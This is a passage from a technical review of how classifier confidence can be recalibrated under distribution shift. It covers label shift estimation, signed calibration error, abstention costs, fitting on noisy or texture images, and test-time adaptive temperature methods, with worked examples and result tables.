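EM has a different weakness, because it assumes calibrated source probabilities, which modern networks often don't produce, whereas the confusion matrix method tolerates poor calibration (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*). So an engineer who uses EM has to recalibrate on source data first, and fitting only a temperature may not be enough. If a filter's average spam probability on source mail is 55% when only half of that mail is spam, EM will find a shift where there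 is none. Alexandari and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a constant for each class as well as a temperature. At the best fit, these constants make the average probability of each class equal to its frequency in the validation set. For streams of unlabelled data, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, use a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the class proportions.

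Label shift has its own overlap condition. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) requires every class to occur in the source data. This is much easier to satisfy than overlap between two sets of photographs, although a new disease would violate it.

### Measuring and reducing calibration error without target labels

Popordanoska and colleagues use the class weights to estimate a classifier's calibration error on the target. The unknown quantity is how often class k occurs among target inputs with a given score s. Under label shift,

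$$P_t(Y=k\mid f(X)=s) = \frac{w_k\,P_s(Y=k,\,f(X)=s)}{P_t(f(X)=s)}.$$

The numerator comes from labelled source data and the denominator from unlabelled target data. In the spam filter example, 20% of source emails are spam with a link, the weight for spam is 0.2, and 13% of new emails have links. The estimated probability that a new email with a link is spam is therefore 0.2 × 20% / 13% = 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.07 for emails without links. The old probabilities differ from these estimates by 0.49 and 0.33, so their estimated calibration error is 0.13 × 0.49 + 0.87 × 0.33 = 0.35. In practice, scores rarely repeat, so the researchers count examples in bins with equal numbers of predictions.

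The researchers tested the estimator on ResNets with 20 to 152 layers, using image datasets in which some classes were up to a hundred times as common as others in either the source or the target. The estimates were reliable across networks and datasets, and were more accurate with the true class frequencies. These tests favour the estimator because the shift was created by resampling the classes, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds.

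*LaSCal* (2024), by the same team, uses the estimator to recalibrate, choosing the map that minimizes the estimated target error. The map leaves the predicted classes unchanged, which is convenient but limits the repair, because a two-class map with that property must give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.5. The emails whose spam probability fell from 0.80 to 0.31 would therefore still get at least 0.50, an error of at least 19 points. Correcting the odds would remove this error.

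### Tests in which the type of shift is known

When a correction fails on real data, it is hard to tell whether the assumption was false or the estimate was poor. Afrin and Shihab separated these two causes by constructing shifts from the real scores of 12 language models that judge answers. Each time, they drew 200 source examples and 2,000 target examples and fitted Platt scaling with a nonnegative slope on the source. The table gives the mean Brier score on the target. "Estimated correction" means EM under label shift and importance weighting otherwise.

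| Shift | Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the strong covariate shift, answers were right 75% of the time when the score was below the median and 25% of the time when it was above. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so a map fitted on the source had little data where the target needed it. Weighting achieved nearly all of the gain possible with the true weights. That gain is smaller than it looks, because always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Even with perfect weights, Platt scaling with a non-negative slope can't represent accuracy that falls as the score rises.

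Under the mild covariate shift, a single curve fitted both source and target, so there was little to correct. Under label shift, EM gave about a third of the improvement that the true class frequencies gave. For conditional shift, Afrin and Shihab kept the distribution of scores the same but reversed the relation between score and correctness. No correction helped, as the impossibility proof would suggest.

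They then moved from constructed shifts to natural ones, fitting the map on one of eight language tasks, such as school mathematics or summarising dialogues, and applying it to another. Platt scaling had a mean Brier score of 0.362 both with and without importance weights. The domain classifier separated source texts from target texts perfectly in the typical case, and the weights came out almost equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. When source and target don't overlap, the domain classifier is about equally certain that every source text comes from the source, so all the weights are tiny, and rescaling them to average 1 makes them all about 1. The engineer then gets the ordinary unweighted fit, with no sign of an error unless someone checks the domain classifier.

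Afrin and Shihab conclude that the source and target texts were nearly disjoint, as measured by the words and word pairs in the questions. This is plausible because the tasks are so different, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. They trained each domain classifier on 24 source texts and 16 target texts, then used it to weight the same source texts. With so few texts and a separate feature for each word, a classifier could probably also separate two random samples from a single task.

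Applying the EM correction on top of Platt scaling worsened the mean Brier score from 0.362 to about 0.437. This was also worse than the raw scores' 0.414, though that comparison is uncertain because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. On answers from a second language model, the correction was again worse than no recalibration. Afrin and Shihab infer that the natural shifts were not label shifts. That is likely, but EM had only 16 target scores, and by their own argument the failure of an estimated correction doesn't show which assumption was false.

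### Testing the assumptions with unlabelled data

Overlap is the easiest condition to check. An engineer can train the domain classifier on part of the inputs and test it on the rest. If the classifier separates source from target almost perfectly on the held-out inputs, the weights are useless in that representation. The effective sample size is a weaker check. It is low when a few weights dominate, but it can be close to its maximum both when there is no shift and when there is no overlap.

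Covariate shift also assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed the same. This can't be tested without target labels, because any change in the distribution of inputs is compatible with it as long as the source and target overlap.

Unlabeled data can rule out label shift but cannot confirm it. If label shift holds, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes in some proportion. The spam filter found links in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, so between 10% and 40% of new emails must contain links. The observed share of 13% is within that range, so both of the previous section's explanations remain possible. A classifier with many different scores allows a stricter test, because one unknown proportion then has to reproduce the whole distribution of scores.

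The engineer can tell covariate shift from label shift by reading and labeling 20 of the new emails without links. About eight will be spam under covariate shift, and one or two under label shift.

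## What happens when the correction is too strong?

An engineer who expects a shift can lower the network's confidence in advance by fitting the recalibration map on data that are harder than the source. If the data stay easy, confidence will be below accuracy, and a system that relies on that confidence will reject good predictions.

The two-class network from the worked example is right on 90% of source inputs, where its best temperature is 1.82, and on 60% of inputs under shift B, where its best temperature is 8.63. If the engineer fits the temperature on shift B and then uses the network on source data, a logit gap of 4.0 gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−4.0/8.63)) = 0.61, which is 29 points too low. Without any correction, the confidence would be only 8 points too high. The NLL on source data is 0.33 at the best temperature, 0.42 with no correction and 0.53 at 8.63.

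### Abstention

Many systems abstain and pass the case to a person when confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the network with T = 8.63 abstains on every source input, although it would be right on 90% of them. Under shift B, the network with T = 1.82 makes the opposite error. Its confidence is 0.87, so it never abstains, although it is wrong 40% of the time.

Whether underconfidence or overconfidence is worse depends on how much a mistake costs. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense if a mistake costs as much as 3.3 human reviews, because accepting a prediction with a 30% chance of being wrong then costs as much as one review on average. On 100 source inputs, an underconfident model that always abstains costs 100 reviews, while accepting every prediction would cost 33. On 100 shift-B inputs, an overconfident model that accepts every prediction costs the equivalent of 133 reviews,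 while always abstaining would cost 100. The extra cost is therefore 67 reviews for underconfidence and 33 for overconfidence. If a mistake costs seven reviews, the threshold rises to 0.86, and the extra cost becomes 30 reviews for underconfidence and 180 for overconfidence.

Some systems instead abstain on a fixed share of inputs, such as the least confident 10%. With two classes, the temperature doesn't affect which inputs these systems abstain on, because it never changes how inputs rank by confidence. With more classes, it can change the ranking somewhat.

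*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used an abstention test to compare pairs of image classifiers in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated. In one pair, the larger network's classification error was 8 points lower, and the smaller network's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The larger network had the lower total cost at all abstention rates up to 70%, and most other pairs gave similar results. The paper concludes that, within the families of networks it studied and under these costs, engineers should choose the most accurate model. But it compared the networks at equal abstention rates, where a uniformly underconfident network would have lost little or nothing, and the differences in ECE were only about one to three points. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover a system with a fixed threshold and a confidence that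 is 29 points too low.

### Giving calibration error a sign

In the example, the ECE is 29% on source data at T = 8.63 and 27% under shift B at T = 1.82. The two figures are almost the same, although one system rejects every prediction and the other accepts every prediction. ECE can't distinguish them because it uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin. Without the absolute value, we get the signed calibration error:

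$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The sum is +29 points in the first case and −27 in the second, where a positive value means underconfidence, as in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023). It equals the accuracy minus the average confidence, so it doesn't depend on the number of bins, and its absolute value can't exceed the ECE, by the earlier bound on calibration error.

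If the signed error is smaller in size than the ECE, the classifier is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that sum to the total. For the 100 predictions in the first section, these parts would be 8.5 points and 1 point.

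A signed error near zero can mean good calibration or large errors in opposite directions that cancel, so *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends using signed error alongside ECE. In the experiments of *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, signed error and ECE were usually almost equal in size, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

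Pooling data across conditions can hide miscalibration in both ECE and signed error. For the temperature fitted on source and shift-B images together, errors of 13 and 14.5 points in opposite directions cancel, so the pooled ECE and pooled signed error are both only about one point in size. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns that ECE can be severely underestimated for this reason. Checking for underconfidence therefore requires a separate signed error for each condition.

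### Fitting on noisy images

Tomani and colleagues tried to prepare recalibration maps for an unknown shift using only the usual validation images.

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean validation images. Choose ten accuracy levels, evenly spaced from that value down to chance, which is one divided by the number of classes.
2. For each level, search for the strength of Gaussian noise that brings the network's accuracy to that level. The noise is a random number added to each pixel.
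3. Pool the ten copies of the validation set, keeping the original labels.
4. Fit a recalibration map on the pool in the usual way.

The average accuracy on the pool is halfway between clean accuracy and chance. For an ImageNet network with 74.5% accuracy on clean images, the halfway point is about 37%, so the procedure fits the map to data much harder than the source data.

The table shows the ECE (%) on distorted test images for maps fitted on clean or noisy validation images. As before, the researchers pooled ten strengths of each distortion and averaged the results over the distortion types.

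| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetv2 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
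| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB7 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 20.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

Fitting on noisy images improved isotonic regression on all eleven networks and temperature scaling on nine. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that the method works for unfamiliar shifts, because the test distortions there were geometric, such as rotation and zoom, while several of the ImageNet distortions are themselves kinds of pixel noise. The method also lowered the ECE of every map tested with a ResNet50 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

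VGG19 on ImageNet is the clearest failure. With temperature scaling, its calibration error rose from 4.5% to 9.3% on the noisy images, which is worse than with no correction. Temperature scaling also worsened both proper scores relative to no correction, raising the NLL from 2.94 to 2.97 and the Brier score from 0.688 to 0.699. The likely cause is underconfidence, because a higher temperature lowers confidence everywhere and can increase calibration error only where confidence ends up below accuracy.

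The average calibration error over distortion strengths favours fitting on noisy images, because the test images cover the same range, from clean to very hard, as the images used for fitting. Tomani and colleagues also plotted the ImageNet errors by strength. Unlike a temperature fitted on clean images, one fitted on noisy images had about the same error on undistorted images as no correction, and its error fell as the distortion grew. Isotonic regression fitted on noisy images did well on both undistorted and heavily distorted images, and its in-distribution error was comparable to that of the standard maps.

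The kind of distortion used for fitting matters too. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the researchers replaced the Gaussian noise with four other distortions, including blur and changes in colour saturation. Temperature scaling then had an error of 10.2%, compared with 5.3% when fitted with Gaussian noise and 15.8% when fitted on clean images. They take this as evidence that Gaussian noise represents shifts in general. But it may only show that the noise better matched the strength of the test distortions, since their procedure adds noise until accuracy falls to chance, and most of the test distortions also reduced accuracy to chance.

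### Is one parameter too few?

Tomani and colleagues suggest that temperature scaling loses calibration on source data because it lacks expressive power. It has only one parameter and can't change the order of the classes, so it can't calibrate predictions well on both clean and heavily distorted images.

The worked example supports part of this explanation. For the pool of source and shift-B images, the best single temperature is wrong by at least 13 points on each half. Isotonic regression correctly assigns a confidence of 0.90 to inputs with a logit gap of 4.0 and 0.60 to inputs with a gap of 3.5. It can do this only because the two groups have different raw scores, so it couldn't separate shifts A and B, which have the same scores.

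The shape of the map matters more than the number of parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling has four parameters and uses fitted weights to average the tempered probabilities, the original probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. In the worked example, none of these three can rise by more than 3 points between a gap of 3.5 and a gap of 4.0, whatever the temperature. Their weighted average therefore can't produce the 30-point rise needed to fit the data. In the experiments, this map also had a much higher error on source data after fitting on noisy images.

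Keeping the order of the classes is probably not why the temperature-based maps did worse under small shifts. The version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class did much better than those maps under the same shifts, though slightly worse than ordinary isotonic regression on source data.

One result doesn't fit the explanation. Tomani and colleagues also tested isotonic regression applied after temperature scaling. This combination is very flexible and can change the predicted class, yet its in-distribution error rose substantially, like that of temperature scaling alone. With two classes, the combination would give exactly the same result as isotonic regression alone, because a temperature doesn't change the order of the scores. With more classes, a high temperature can reorder the inputs. Perhaps it gives clean and noisy images similar scores, which isotonic regression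 could then no longer separate, but they did not test this. They still recommend the combination, along with plain isotonic regression, to engineers who care most about in-distribution calibration, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

Plain isotonic regression has a different cost. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it could reduce accuracy substantially when the validation set was small.

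### Networks that are underconfident from the start

Training can make a network underconfident, just as a temperature that is too high can. Minderer and colleagues measured a network's confidence by its optimal temperature on each dataset, which is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. Most of their networks were slightly overconfident on clean ImageNet images and became more overconfident as corruption increased. The exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of networks trained partly on images that another network had labelled. These networks were strongly underconfident on clean images, and their ECE could fall as corruption increased.

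Suppose a two-class network has an accuracy of 90% and a confidence of 0.78 on clean images, and an accuracy of 60% and a confidence of 0.63 on severely corrupted ones. Its calibration error falls from 12 points to 3 under corruption, but only because accuracy falls twice as far as confidence. A temperature of 0.58, fitted on the clean images, removes the error there but raises it to 12 points on the corrupted images. The network seemed robust before recalibration because its underconfidence on clean images offset most of the shift towards overconfidence that corruption caused.

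Minderer and colleagues found that after temperature scaling on clean images, ECE rose with corruption for every model family, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. This supports the explanation given earlier for why temperature scaling worsened EfficientNetB7's calibration on distorted images, although that network may have been trained differently.

The underconfidence probably comes from label smoothing, a training method that takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 instead of 1 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so the network learns to be less certain. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the study trained this way.

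Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before recalibration, networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They conclude that smoothing only shifts confidence, as a temperature does, but without fitting the size of the shift to data.

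*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration improved the calibration of current image models on source data and under mild corruption, but could worsen it under severe shift. The worsening was clearest in the EVA model. Initial underconfidence would explain the worsening here too.

### Adding unrelated images to the validation set

A milder way to lower confidence is to include a few images that belong to none of the classes when fitting the correction. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, tissue slides with different staining, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings in place of photographs.

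They added about one unrelated image, taken from a collection of texture photographs, for every ten validation images. An unrelated image has no correct class, so they labeled each one with equal probability for every class. They then fitted the map on the combined set with the usual loss.

To estimate the effect, we assume that the two-class network is as confident on textures as on source images, with a logit gap of 4.0. The fit averages an accuracy of 0.90 on ten source images with a target of 0.50 on one texture image, which gives a confidence of (10 × 0.90 + 0.50)/11 = 0.86 and raises the temperature from 1.82 to 2.17. This makes the network underconfident by about 4 points on source data, while its overconfidence falls from 7 points to 3 under shift A and from 27 to 23 under shift B. The gain under each shift is about the same as the loss on the source, so the stronger correction is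 worthwhile only if shifted data are common or overconfidence is the worse error.

In the experiments, recalibration maps fitted with texture images had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. The choice of map mattered much less. Ordinary temperature scaling with texture images gave the most consistent results, and a more elaborate map that adjusts its strength to each input did no better. The benefit didn't depend on whether the textures resembled the task's images. They resemble ordinary photographs, for example, but not medical scans.

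On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on source data and calibration on shifted data. Maps fitted with texture images sometimes had a substantially higher ECE on source data. The best share of texture images also varied between tasks. The researchers chose 10% because it was a good compromise for most tasks and maps, but an engineer with only source data can't measure the gain under shift.

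Training on unrelated images can similarly worsen calibration on in-distribution data. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to give equal probabilities on a large set of miscellaneous small pictures. On CIFAR-100, this training lowered average confidence on other unrelated images from 51% to 22% and barely changed accuracy, but ECE on the CIFAR-100 test images rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, confidence on unrelated images fell even further, from 62% to 16%, and ECE stayed at 0.9%. House numbers look very different from other pictures, which may have made it easier for the network to be confident about house numbers and uncertain about everything else.

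Roschewitz and colleagues also combined label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions during training. Without recalibration, networks trained this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks their ECE was half that of ordinary training. This result is compatible with the objection by Minderer and colleagues, because a method that lowers confidence everywhere will look good on shifted data. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than the ordinary one.

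Texture images stopped helping when Roschewitz and colleagues combined three networks into an ensemble. The images often raised ECE under shift, for example on the retina, mammogram and tissue tasks, and raised it even more on source data. A plausible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, and texture images then lower it further. For example, if two networks give 0.9 to opposite classes in a two-class task, their average is 0.5 for each class.

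The order of temperature fitting and averaging had a similar effect. Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while fitting one temperature after averaging gave a lower ECE on source data for most tasks. Fitting after averaging probably removes the underconfidence that averaging creates, a correction that helps only while the data stay the same. For ensembles that may face a shift, the researchers recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each network before averaging, without texture images.

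## How well do corrections that adjust to each test set work?

Because networks usually become less confident on harder data, several methods use a network's outputs on unlabelled test data to decide how strong the correction should be. These methods assume that a given fall in confidence always comes with about the same fall in accuracy, but they don't require the shift to be a covariate shift or a label shift.

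### Mixing an easy and a hard correction

Zou and colleagues showed that a temperature works badly when the data used to fit it are much easier or harder than the test data. They used this result to build the adaptive calibrator ensemble (ACE), which has four steps.

1. Fit a recalibration map on the ordinary validation set, which is the easy set.
2. Make a hard set by keeping every validation image that the network gets wrong and adding one correctly classified image for every ten wrong ones. Accuracy on this set is 1/11, or 9.1%. Fit another map on it.
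3. Run the network on the unlabelled test set and compute a weight,

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the test set}}{\text{average confidence on the easy set}}.$$

4. For each test input, combine the logits from the two maps as α times the easy logits plus (1 − α) times the hard logits.

When both maps are temperatures, this is the same as mixing their reciprocals:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

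Suppose the two temperatures are 1.2 and 2.4, and average confidence falls from 0.80 on the validation set to 0.60 on the test set. Then α is 0.75 and the combined temperature is 1.37. If the test data resemble the validation data, α is close to 1 and the network stays near its ordinary temperature.

Zou and colleagues tested ACE on a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, using an easy set of 25,000 images and a hard set of 5,885. The table gives ECE in per cent on six shifted test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, in three versions that differ in how its makers selected the images.

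| Test set | No correction | Frozen temperature | ACE, temperatures | Frozen spline | ACE, splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, threshold | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-V2, top images | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Sketches | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| Renditions | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
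| Adversarial | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 | 45.4 | 31.1 |

ACE made little difference on ImageNet-V2, where the frozen maps already did well. On the sketches and renditions, it cut calibration error by about a third compared with the frozen temperature and by at least half compared with the frozen spline. Predictions on the adversarial images remained badly miscalibrated with either map.

ACE's main advantage over fitting on noisy images is that it doesn't worsen calibration when the test data hasn't shifted. On ordinary ImageNet test images, ACE left the temperature's ECE at 2.0% and the spline's at 0.9%. Fitting on noisy validation images, as Tomani and colleagues proposed, raised these errors to 5.8% and 8.2%. But the noisy fit did better on the renditions, where it gave the spline an ECE of 2.9%.

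The weight α doesn't need many test images, since batches of 64 gave about the same ECE as the full test set. But its formula has no derivation, and Zou and colleagues describe the method as intuitive. When they used test labels to search for the best α, the formula came close to that value on the matched ImageNet-V2 set but was further off on the sketches and adversarial images. The best ratio of misclassified to correctly classified images in the hard set also differed between test sets, and they chose a ratio of ten empirically.

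### Borrowing a temperature from distorted images

In surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC), Salvador and colleagues look for a labelled dataset on which the network is about as confident as it is on the test set. They make five copies of the validation set, pixelated with increasing strength, and fit a temperature on each copy and on the clean original. Then they compute the network's average confidence on the unlabelled test images and use the temperature from the version of the validation set with the closest average confidence.

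An engineer can compute the six temperatures in advance, and 100 test images were enough to choose between them. Comparing the whole distribution of confidence instead of the average made no significant difference, and the choice of distortion had little effect on ECE.

A simpler version, surrogate temperature scaling (STS), fits one temperature on all six sets together and needs no test images. The table compares both methods with TransCal, the importance-weighting method from the section on label-free assumptions, by ECE in per cent. The ImageNet rows use a 50-layer ResNet. The Office-Home row averages 12 shifts between picture styles, and the VisDA row averages six networks trained with different adaptation methods.

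| Test data | No correction | Frozen temperature | SAC | STS | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet sketches | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 52.2 |
| Office-Home | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| VisDA | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 27.2 |

SAC lowered the error on sketches about as much as ACE did, and it gave the lowest error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with distortions other than pixelation. On Office-Home, it was slightly worse on average than no correction, and worse on seven of the 12 shifts.

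The Office-Home results suggest why. On four of the shifts, SAC's error equals the frozen temperature's to two decimal places, so SAC almost certainly matched the test images to the undistorted validation set. One of these was the shift from art to clip art, where the ECE was 28%. The network was badly miscalibrated on the clip art but about as confident on it as on clean source images, probably because it was also trained on unlabelled target images. That training pushes the network to treat target images like source images, which can raise its confidence on them even when its predictions are wrong.

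Adapting a network while it is in use may cause a similar problem. A common method called TENT updates the network on unlabelled test images to make its predictions more certain. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports TENT's calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images separately for right and wrong predictions, and both errors rose with the severity of the corruption. The error is one minus the confidence for right predictions and the confidence itself for wrong ones, so the right predictions became less confident and the wrong ones more confident. These changes partly cancel in the overall average, which ACE and SAC rely on.

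*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) matches the outputs of two models, rather than one model's outputs on two datasets. It adjusts foundation models such as CLIP, which compares images with text descriptions. CLIP's raw similarity scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. The method chooses the temperature that brings these probabilities closest, on average over the unlabelled test set, to those of a smaller model trained for the task. According to the paper, the smaller model is usually somewhat overconfident under shift. The foundation model is therefore likely to become somewhat overconfident too.

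### Estimating accuracy first

Garg and colleagues proved that no accuracy estimator works for every shift, but they also proposed one that works for many. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the network's accuracy on that data. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target inputs above the same threshold.

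Suppose a network classifies 80% of its validation images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.65 on 80% of all validation images. The threshold is then 0.65. If only 60% of the target images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The estimate is right if the share of images above the threshold still equals the share classified correctly on the target data, even if the images above the threshold are not the ones classified correctly.

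The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimates of target accuracy. All the networks are DenseNets with a temperature fitted on source data. The first estimate is the average confidence on the target. The second is the rate at which two separately trained networks agree, and the third is ATC with negative entropy in place of confidence. In the last three rows, the test images show subtypes that were absent from the training data.

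| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| RxRx1, cell images | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

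Garg and colleagues summarise the gain as an error two to four times lower than that of earlier methods, but individual gains range from almost nothing on RxRx1 to about sevenfold on the natural ImageNet shifts.

An engineer can use an accuracy estimate to set the temperature, adjusting T until the average confidence on the unlabelled target inputs equals the estimate. The "average confidence" column in the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy that the frozen temperature leaves, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. After the adjustment, the remaining gap would be roughly ATC's own error. On the natural ImageNet shifts, the gap would shrink from 6 points to less than 1, but on new subtypes in Nonliving-26 it would still be 18 points. Even if average confidence matched accuracy exactly, the model could still be miscalibrated.

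Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, tried this approach on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, partly by averaging the features of each item's neighbours. Bahi analyses a simple case with two classes, where each link joins two items of the same class with probability h. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the difference between the classes by 2h − 1, so the difference shrinks as h falls towards one half.

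If the network is calibrated on the source graph, a prediction with logit t has a confidence of σ(t), but its accuracy on the target graph is σ(κt). The number κ depends on h and on the noise in the features, and the best temperature is 1/κ. When every item has the same large number of neighbours in both graphs, Bahi's formulas for the mean and variance give

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,/\,\bigl(4h_t(1-h_t)r^2+\sigma^2\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,/\,\bigl(4h_s(1-h_s)r^2+\sigma^2\bigr)},$$

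where h_s and h_t are the source and target values of h, the class means lie at distance r on either side of zero, and σ² is the variance of the feature noise. With r = σ, a fall in h from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a κ of 0.37 and a best temperature of 2.7. If h falls below one half, κ is negative and the network is wrong more often than right, which no positive temperature can correct.

The accuracy on the target graph is the average of σ(κt) over its items. This average rises with κ, so knowing the accuracy is enough to find κ from unlabelled data. Bahi estimated the accuracy with standard label-free estimators and used it to find κ. This halved the calibration gap on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on five real graphs. A single temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration on all five, so the unreliability came from the accuracy estimates, not from using one temperature.

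### A temperature for each input

Bahi also shows that if a shift affects all items in the same way, giving each item its own temperature can't improve on using a single temperature for all of them. But real test sets contain both easy and hard inputs, and a method that recognises the hard ones could lower confidence only on those.

In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), Joy, Pinto and colleagues train a small extra model to predict a temperature for each input, leaving the classifier unchanged.

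1. Take the features that the classifier computes for each labelled validation image, just before its final layer.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on them. This is a network that compresses each list of features into a short code, here with one bell-shaped cluster of codes per class.
3. Measure how likely the image's code is under each cluster, and feed these likelihoods into a small network that outputs a temperature.
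4. Train the two networks together. Part of the loss is the NLL after temperature scaling, which favours a low temperature when the classifier is right and a high one when it is wrong.

The extra model must be trained on data the classifier has not seen. The classifier gets almost everything right on its own training data, so the extra model would learn to assign high confidence everywhere. On CIFAR-10, images near the centre of a cluster contributed little to the calibration error, and most wrong predictions were for images far from the centre.

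The table gives ECE in per cent for classifiers trained with the usual loss, averaged over several training runs.

| Data | Network | No correction | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | WideResNet | 15.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
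| CIFAR-10, corrupted | ResNet50 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | WideResNet | 18.6 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | ResNet50 | 24.3 | 11.8 | 11.7 |

On corrupted images, a per-input temperature lowered ECE by at most 0.2 points more than a single temperature did in three of the four cases, while its standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 1.3 points. When ensembles and classifiers trained with the Brier score are included, the per-input temperature had a lower ECE in all 12 comparisons on corrupted data, by up to 2.2 points. This suggests a real but small benefit that leaves most of the error from the shift in place.

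Joy and colleagues also plotted the temperatures on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of similar images. Wrong predictions got higher temperatures than right ones on CIFAR-10, but both got high temperatures on CIFAR-10.1. The extra model still assigned high temperatures to hard images, but those temperatures no longer showed which ones the classifier would get wrong.

Later methods use other signs that an input is unfamiliar. Roschewitz and colleagues describe density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature based on how far an input's features lie from their nearest neighbours, and energy-based calibration, which derives the temperature from the overall size of the logits. The energy-based method had the best published results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, especially when combined with the density-aware one. But on the natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied,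 such methods did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

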